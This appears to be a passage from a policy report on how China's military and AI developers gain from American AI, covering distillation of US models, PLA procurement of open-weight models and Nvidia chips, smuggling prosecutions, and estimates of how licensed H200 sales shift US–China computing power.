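Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes using the strong model to remove errors from training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. In each case the strong model runs in someone else's data centre, which leaves the developer's own chips free for other work.

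AI companies routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. CNAS cites an outside estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion word fragments, and compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model. If the data were divided equally among the three companies, each would have 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, which is a lot but less than the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims.

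Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The Chinese government rejects such accusations, and Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Nobody outside these companies can measure how much they gained from distillation. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Small distilled models lose much of the original model's ability. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a 32-billion-parameter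 model distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent.

If Epoch AI is roughly right, chips still matter even when a company can use distillation. Suppose a Chinese company has 1 unit of compute, and distilling an American model lets it perform as if it had 3. If it buys enough chips to double its compute, it performs as if it had 6. Distillation leaves the proportional benefit of buying chips unchanged, at least until the company has learned all it can from the American model.

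Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent Chinese developers distil mainly because they lack the good data that large internet companies can get from their other businesses. If so, a shortage of chips did not cause the copying, and more chips would not end it. But Alibaba, which has plenty of its own data, has also been accused of distilling, which suggests that a lack of data is not the whole explanation.

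Distillation also lets the PLA benefit from American AI without going through a Chinese company. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, many of them from military institutions (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). It describes a paper in which researchers in PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. Reuters says the unit works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation study that covers what appears to be the same paper, identifies the unit as possibly part of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

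Other military researchers used distillation to shrink image-recognition models until they could run on drones. These projects need few chips, so refusing to sell H200s would hardly affect them. But they transfer only narrow skills, and the student models remain weaker than their teachers. Cheung calls distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". He notes that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so the PLA may have gone further since.

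### Military-civil fusion and the PLA's suppliers

Military-civil fusion, Beijing's programme for moving technology between civilian and military users, grew out of an older policy that worked in the opposite direction. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the manufacturers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi Jinping it became a central part of defence policy. The aim now is to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and let more civilian companies compete for military contracts. Beijing has used the term less in recent years, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in the underlying goals.

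A CSET study is the largest public survey of who sells AI to the PLA. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

The traditional defence industry still leads. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company. State-owned companies in the group of 338 won contracts worth $242.9 million, averaging about $747,000 each. But 243 of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than state companies or research institutions did, though theirs averaged only about $170,000. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, whose 20 contracts included one for a speech-processing and translation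 system.

Some of these vendors probably have state ties that they do not advertise. The data also leave out classified contracts, and the researchers do not claim that the public ones are representative. PLA demand does seem to be growing. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent. (The study gives 16 per cent, which does not match its own figures.)

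The PLA's contracts are far too small to pay for training a leading AI model, but they are large enough to pay for adapting an existing one to a military task. At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $170,000 would pay for five to seven H200s and nothing else. Civilian customers and investors have already paid to train those existing models.

The range of suppliers also makes it harder to restrict them one by one. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and the vast majority face no American sanctions. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul said the variety of technologies on order "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain" China's military modernisation. Chip controls have an advantage here because only a few companies train the models that the smaller vendors build on. McFaul and Bresnick argued in April 2026 that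 slowing China's leading commercial developers should slow the PLA too, because those companies, and apparently not the government, produce the country's most capable models.

### How a PLA unit gets a model

A PLA unit can hire a contractor to supply an AI model. The unit publishes a request, companies bid, and the winner installs a model along with the servers and software the unit needs. The contractor can use a model that another company trained. For example, a small company can build a translation system around DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's involvement, so the developers of the models the PLA uses cannot be identified from a list of contract winners.

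A unit with competent engineers can also download an open-weight model itself. Even a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick. The engineers can copy it to a server on a closed network and train it further on their own documents. The developer cannot see what they do with it or switch it off. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and by March 2026 other people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

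The table lists PLA requests that name particular models. They come from McFaul and Bresnick's review of procurement documents and from the House committees' report, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to run on a military office network and adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
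| March 2025 | A cyber range, where staff practise attack and defence | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, extraction of key information, flight-path analysis, image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | Control of a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | Propaganda and "psychological attack" | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
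| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents, with no internet connection | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also found that a PLA laboratory had requested Nvidia chips for research that uses DeepSeek and Qwen models to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

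These requests, like the PLA requests described earlier, do not show that anyone built the systems. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. Requests for DeepSeek-based tools are also rare. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents containing them over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

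Award notices are better evidence because they come after the PLA has chosen a supplier and usually agreed a price. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. There are also signs of use outside the procurement records. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-based system. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) reports that the state arms manufacturer Norinco has shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour.

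An annex to the House report describes a more direct connection. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. The PLA could have downloaded Zhipu's open models without a visit, so if the visits did concern AI, the bureau may have wanted something else, such as technical help or an unreleased model.

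The PLA can benefit from American chips without using them itself, because a company can train a model on Nvidia chips and the PLA can then run it on Chinese ones. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because it would worry about their security. PLA units have asked for them anyway, and avoiding them would not stop the PLA from using models trained on them.

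### Models that every military can download

The US armed forces can download Chinese open-weight models too. If every military has the same model, the chips used to train it may have made all of them more capable without changing the balance of power. But the PLA probably gains more, because American forces can already use stronger closed models from American companies. American forces also have reason to distrust Chinese software, and the chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

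The PLA's ability to download American models is a bigger problem for the argument. The laboratory studying radar and infrared planned to use a version of DeepSeek with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek's only release of that size at the time was Meta's Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained further on answers from R1. The research would therefore probably have relied on a model that Meta had trained in the United States on American chips and then given away. No restriction on chip sales to China could have kept that model from the PLA.

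A chip sale therefore helps the PLA by this route only to the extent that the best model it can get from Chinese companies is better than the best it could get elsewhere. That difference was small in 2024 but has since grown, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The House committees concluded that the United States has no competitive alternative at a similar price. Chinese companies may also give the PLA unpublished models.

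### Whether adoption improves performance

The premise that adoption improves military performance is the least supported of the three. There is good evidence that compute improves models and that the PLA seeks civilian models, but no public study has measured how much a language model improves any PLA unit's performance.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because it implies that planners would spend only about 17 seconds on each scenario. The claim also doesn't address whether the assessments are right, which a commander would need to know.

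Some Chinese military specialists also have doubts about using these models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small vehicles in the field. They preferred V3, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes produced dangerous plans, for example by assigning targets too aggressively. (R1 and V3 are actually the same size, but V3 answers faster because it writes out less reasoning.) Other evaluations found inconsistent response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. The security company Recorded Future (2025) warned that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's intelligence analysis less objective.

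Civilian models are more likely to be useful to a military for routine tasks such as translation, because civilian users already get good results from them and staff can check samples of the output. The evidence is also stronger for cyber operations. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a freely available Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Breaking into a military network takes many of the same skills as breaking into a bank's.

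## Attempts by the Chinese military to buy the chips directly

A PLA unit that adapts a civilian AI model with secret data needs its own hardware. Many units have asked for American accelerators, even though American rules are meant to keep such chips away from military users. The main public evidence is again Chinese procurement records, which seldom show whether the supplier delivered.

### What the procurement records contain

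The largest study comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, by its analyst John Costello (2026), examines more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular accelerator, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, so the A100 and A800 together make up nearly half.

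Some of the 540 attempts to buy chips broke no American law because they came before the restrictions. The A100 and H100 have needed a licence since 2022, and the A800 and H800 since October 2023. *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the PLA sought all four models both before and after the restrictions. The buyers came from nearly every branch of the armed forces and included units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber warfare and electronic reconnaissance, bought more than any other branch.

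The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 servers, worth 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. WireScreen's announcement doesn't include the number of accelerators. If each server held eight A100s, a common arrangement, the cluster would have about 3,800 of them and match the arithmetic speed of roughly 1,200 H200s. The price was only about $116,000 per server, so the cluster may have fewer accelerators than that.

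CSET found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Buying chips outright was the most common way the PLA sought American computing power, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A laboratory that studies how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. Two months later, another request was for a server with H20s to run a simulation. WireScreen and CSET both used PLA procurement documents from overlapping years, so their totals cannot be added together.

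C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined purchases by universities and research institutions in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026. In contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, the institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. This is good evidence that restricted chips were on sale in China, but much weaker evidence of military use. In one example, Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. The concern is that the university has worked for a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer.

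Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found buyers with closer military ties. Baptista (2026) reported in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s in October. The university researches military aircraft and missiles, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001. Beihang University, which works for military aviation and space programmes, bought four A800s in April. The outright purchases Baptista describes total 20 chips.

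| Study | Records examined | Period | Buyers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 | 2019–2025 | PLA units, military institutes | More than 540 records naming an accelerator |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents | 2023–2026 | PLA units | Hundreds of requests for American AI hardware |
| C4ADS | Not given | July 2025 – January 2026 | Universities, research institutions | At least 56 restricted chips bought |
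| Baptista | 26 | 2026 | Universities, research institutions | 20 chips bought, others rented |

### How restricted chips reach these buyers

PLA units order Nvidia chips not from Nvidia but through Chinese resellers, which compete for the contracts and find the chips. WireScreen traced 374 companies involved in this trade, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee and one customer. Some had switched their registered business from food trading to selling accelerators in a single day.

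Established dealers have also taken part. In 2022 Sitonholy, then one of Nvidia's "elite" partners, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The records do not show whether Sitonholy delivered them. The Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia says it has done no business with Sitonholy for several years.

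Universities are another route, since they have many civilian reasons to want the chips. CNN found that at least six Chinese universities on the American blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s for its management school from a little-known local supplier. Nothing in the record links the chips to weapons research, though an outsider could not tell whether another department used them.

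Some orders are hard to recognise as chip purchases. Chinese rules encourage the armed forces to buy domestic technology, so units often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside servers from the Chinese manufacturers Sugon or Inspur. These orders were formally for Chinese servers. Other units made the chips part of larger contracts. For example, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a $354,000 contract for building work.

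A unit can also rent chips by the hour. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the unit sends its programs and data over a network, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a 20 million yuan rental agreement with the Chinese company Paratera. Baptista found another supplier offering H800s at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, 20 million yuan would pay for about 230 chips running day and night for a year. CSET found a July 2024 request for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to 10,000 processor cores running for about six weeks. The supplier also had to be able to provide A100s or the older V100s.

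Some institutions may now rely more on renting chips than on buying them. Northwestern Polytechnical bought two accelerators in 2026 but rented at least 56 under five contracts. Its cybersecurity school, for example, signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan apiece. Buying eight H200s at the price the management school paid would have cost about eight times as much.

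The school signed those contracts in January, but Nvidia delivered no licensed H200s to China until the summer, so the rented chips must have been either in China without a licence or in a data centre abroad. At a Senate hearing in December, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, said there were reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was speaking of AI developers, however, and the published PLA records contain little information about where rented servers are.

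Chips that reach China without a licence usually pass through another country first. A company there buys the servers, declares itself the final user and sends them on. The Wire China cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American-made chips into China in 2024. That is slightly more than the largest number of H200s Nvidia could have delivered there under licence by mid-November 2026. C4ADS (2026), a follow-up published in September, traces active routes through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

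American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), a notice from an information-sharing centre in Maryland, describes an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. A much larger case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused two of the company's employees and a broker of using a pass-through company to hide Chinese customers, forging documents and setting out fake equipment for inspectors to count. Super Micro says it is cooperating and that the employees broke its rules.

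### The Megaspeed case

American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company behind Nvidia's troubles in November, since 2024, when they noticed what they called "suspicious activity". *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Since February 2025, Singapore has been looking into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government says that its investigation of Megaspeed's former chief executive is unrelated to espionage.

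On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the new indictment accuses the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao of using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Justice Department says that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

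Prosecutors also allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro employee, kept dealing with Shao after Super Micro suspended business with Megaspeed. Liaw allegedly asked the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the broker pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and the third defendant are fugitives. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and is not a defendant, and the indictment doesn't accuse its former chief executive of anything.

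The broker pleaded guilty to conspiring to break the export rules, but no court has yet found that Megaspeed diverted chips or that any of them reached the PLA. "Ties to the Chinese military" is also a loose description, since the Pentagon says much the same of Tencent, which has American approval to buy accelerators.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

For years Huang denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He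 mostly told them that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

Huang did not accept that Nvidia was at fault. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". This could be true even if many customers were diverting them, because it depends on what Nvidia believed. He told the senators that he learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Huang also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had developed software to help detect it.

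His admission was about smuggling into China in general, not his earlier claim that the PLA can't rely on American chips. He has also said that China does not need them to build up its military. If he meant that the PLA avoids American chips, procurement records show that he is wrong. Even units with reason to worry about security have requested them by name. One cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with network security equipment from four American companies. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks, in which case it would have wanted the same equipment its targets use.

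It is harder to judge whether the PLA depends on American chips. Nvidia says that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and many PLA requests require Chinese technology. But the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, behaved as if Chinese chips were a poor substitute. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, some of its requests for American AI hardware failed, and it reissued them in a different form. Costello told The New York Times that the PLA lowered some technical requirements and took about a year to adapt. Huawei's chips have improved since then, so the PLA may depend on American ones less than it did in 2023.

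### How many chips the PLA has obtained

The records document requests and agreements to supply chips, and some tenders failed, so they don't prove Costello's claim that his data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But it would be surprising if most of the awarded contracts went unfilled. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill an order before they sign, and the university purchases suggest that resellers could get the chips. At least some chips have very probably reached PLA units.

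The documented quantities are small. If each of the 540 records in WireScreen's count was a request for sixteen accelerators, the number the radar laboratory wanted, and suppliers filled every one, the PLA would have received about 8,600 chips over seven years, most of them older than the H200. That is still fewer than the roughly 10,000 licensed H200s that several Chinese internet companies have each reportedly received. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo made a similar point to The New York Times, saying that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more.

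Many military uses need far fewer than a hundred thousand chips. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Computer systems normally store passwords in scrambled form. Hashcat guesses a password, scrambles the guess in the same way and checks whether the results match. If each server had eight A100s and each chip made 60 billion guesses a second, a realistic rate for older scrambling methods, the unit could try every eight-character password in about an hour, so more chips would be of little extra use. Newer methods are deliberately slow, and the same search would take decades.

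Open records miss classified purchases and an unknown part of the ordinary trade. A search for chip names will overlook an order that specifies only a Chinese server, and smuggled servers may never appear in a public tender. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers, which would contain about 50,000 to 67,000 accelerators if an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000. That is roughly a thousand times the number C4ADS counted. Most of these chips probably went to commercial AI developers, who need them and can afford them. But if the PLA received even 5 per cent of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate, it would have received about 7,000 in 2024 alone, close to the generous total for all of WireScreen's records.

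The Jiangnan Institute's difficulties are evidence against the military having a large secret stock of American chips. The institute is among the PLA's most important computing centres and would presumably have had access to such a stock. Other units would also have had little reason to publish requests for a few chips at a time. Direct purchases therefore seem minor compared with the use of civilian models, at least in number of chips, though there is little evidence about secret purchases.

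Licensed sales to civilian companies could still make it easier for the military to buy chips directly. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice the price we assumed earlier for Nvidia's own sales. Part of the difference may be for other equipment or services, but scarcity probably explains some of it. A Chinese internet company that can buy H200s from Nvidia has less reason to buy from smugglers. This would leave more smuggled chips for buyers who cannot get a licence, probably at a lower price, even if the company never let anyone else use its own chips.

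## How much a sale changes each side's computing power

The licences that BIS had approved by May 2026 cover about a hundred times as many chips as the PLA could plausibly have obtained through every purchase in WireScreen's records. If Nvidia and AMD delivered all of them, the main effect would be on China's total computing power, most of which civilian companies control. A simple formula gives the size of that effect:

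net addition = (number of chips × performance per chip) − displaced domestic production

The last term stands for Chinese chips that would have gone into use but don't, because buyers took imported ones.

### A common unit for different chips

Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

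| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 1.32 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

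These are theoretical maximum speeds, and they overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as the H100. The unit also doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably the better chip for inference.

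### The addition from the approved licences

Of the 879,868 approved chips, 579,868 were reportedly H200s, which leaves 300,000 MI325Xs. The H200s equal about 580,000 H100s and the MI325Xs about 396,000, for a total of about 976,000 before subtracting any displaced production. By memory bandwidth, which usually limits inference, the same chips equal about 1.37 million H100s.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will add slightly less than that in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that it will make 1.5 million chips this year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s.

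Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In December 2025 McGuire assumed 400,000 chips for 2025 and a million for 2026, and added an aggressive scenario with twice as many. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for 2025, which matches the aggressive scenario. Huawei has therefore made more chips than most analysts expected, but measured in computing power, its output is still less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

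### Why the sales displace little Chinese production now

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output. Processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis calculated that China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

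*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that American chips would add to China's supply almost one for one, because Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make and would not produce less if their customers also bought imports. Beijing can also protect Huawei's sales by telling companies to buy Chinese chips. The argument is convincing for 2026, but it will weaken if Chinese memory production catches up with demand. It also does not settle whether lost sales would slow Huawei's investment in later years.

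The approved chips would add to China's computing power even if they displaced all of Huawei's 2026 output. The net gain would be about 96,000 H100-equivalents in that case, and 536,000 if they displaced half of it.

Imports can replace rented computing too. A company that rents American chips in Malaysia might stop renting once it has its own H200s, and its computing power would then grow by less than the amount it bought. The formula should subtract the lost rentals as well, but nobody has published an estimate of how much renting the sales would replace.

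### China's total and America's

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can use remotely, up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
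| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second analyst worked backwards from how much computing Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million without remote use.

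ChinaTalk compares its total with a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the American share of the world stock were also 72 per cent, the United States would have about 14.4 million H100-equivalents, five times the Chinese total. Adding the approved chips would raise China's total by 35 per cent and reduce the American lead to less than four to one.

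This exaggerates the effect, because it sets chips approved for delivery in 2026 against the stock of 2025. Nvidia's output this year brings the world stock to at least 43 million. If the shares stay at 72 and 10 per cent, the approved chips would reduce the American lead from about seven to one to about six to one. (The starting ratio is higher here because Epoch AI counts chips by location, so the ones Chinese companies rent abroad don't count as Chinese.)

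The gap is even wider between the largest single sites, which matter for training. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028. If Tencent's 150,000 approved chips were all H200s, the company could build a data centre almost twice Horinger's current size. All the approved chips at one site would have about 84 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

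### What the exports cost the United States

Exports can also reduce the seller's own computing power, because the H200 competes with newer chips for memory and factory capacity. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

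Selling chips that are already in stock may take little computing power from American customers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, more than enough to fill the approved orders, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at the price on offer. Nvidia had made another 250,000 for China by March 2026. At IFP's ratio, making those would have left American customers with up to 425,000 fewer H100-equivalents, mostly through delay. That is under 3 per cent of the computing power the United States probably gets from Nvidia this year, so the sales change the balance mainly by adding to China's total.

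### Forecasts of the American lead

Before the administration decided on the H200, IFP published two studies of how chip sales would change the American lead in 2026. Both counted only chips made that year. One of them, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), considered the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. The last row of the table applies that study's assumptions to the licences BIS approved.

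| Scenario | American computing power divided by China's (chips made in 2026) |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 (Blackwell study), 21–49 (Hopper study) |
| No sales, but smuggling continues | 11.2–11.7 |
| B30A: China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3–4.0 |
| B30A: China buys 45 per cent of it | 1.7–2.4 |
| All American designers sell to China on a large scale | 0.9–1.6 |
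| H200 sales without limit | 1.2–6.7 |
| Approved licences, no smuggling | about 12 |

The range for unlimited H200 sales is wide partly because IFP did not know how many chips China would buy. The estimate also depends on whether American companies use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips can do about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and the H200 can't do at all.

In this model, the approved licences have roughly the same effect as smuggling and much less than unlimited sales. The lead falls from 31:1 to 12:1, but these ratios exclude chips made before 2026. The lead in total stock is much smaller to begin with and changes less.

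The number of chips matters more than how advanced each one is, because a company can make up for older chips by linking more of them. IFP estimates that a Chinese company could match an American training cluster with H200s for about 50 per cent more money. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that selling China millions of H200s could upend the AI race, while limited sales would have much smaller effects. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes choosing how large a lead to keep and limiting exports to preserve it. Under the Blackwell study's assumptions, a ten-to-one lead in new chips would allow sales of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than BIS approved.

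### Converting computing power into time

The Chinese total keeps growing, and so does the American one, so another way to measure a sale is by how much time it saves the buyer. Suppose the leader's computing power grows by a factor of g each year. A rival with less has what the leader had some time ago:

lag in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power) ÷ ln g

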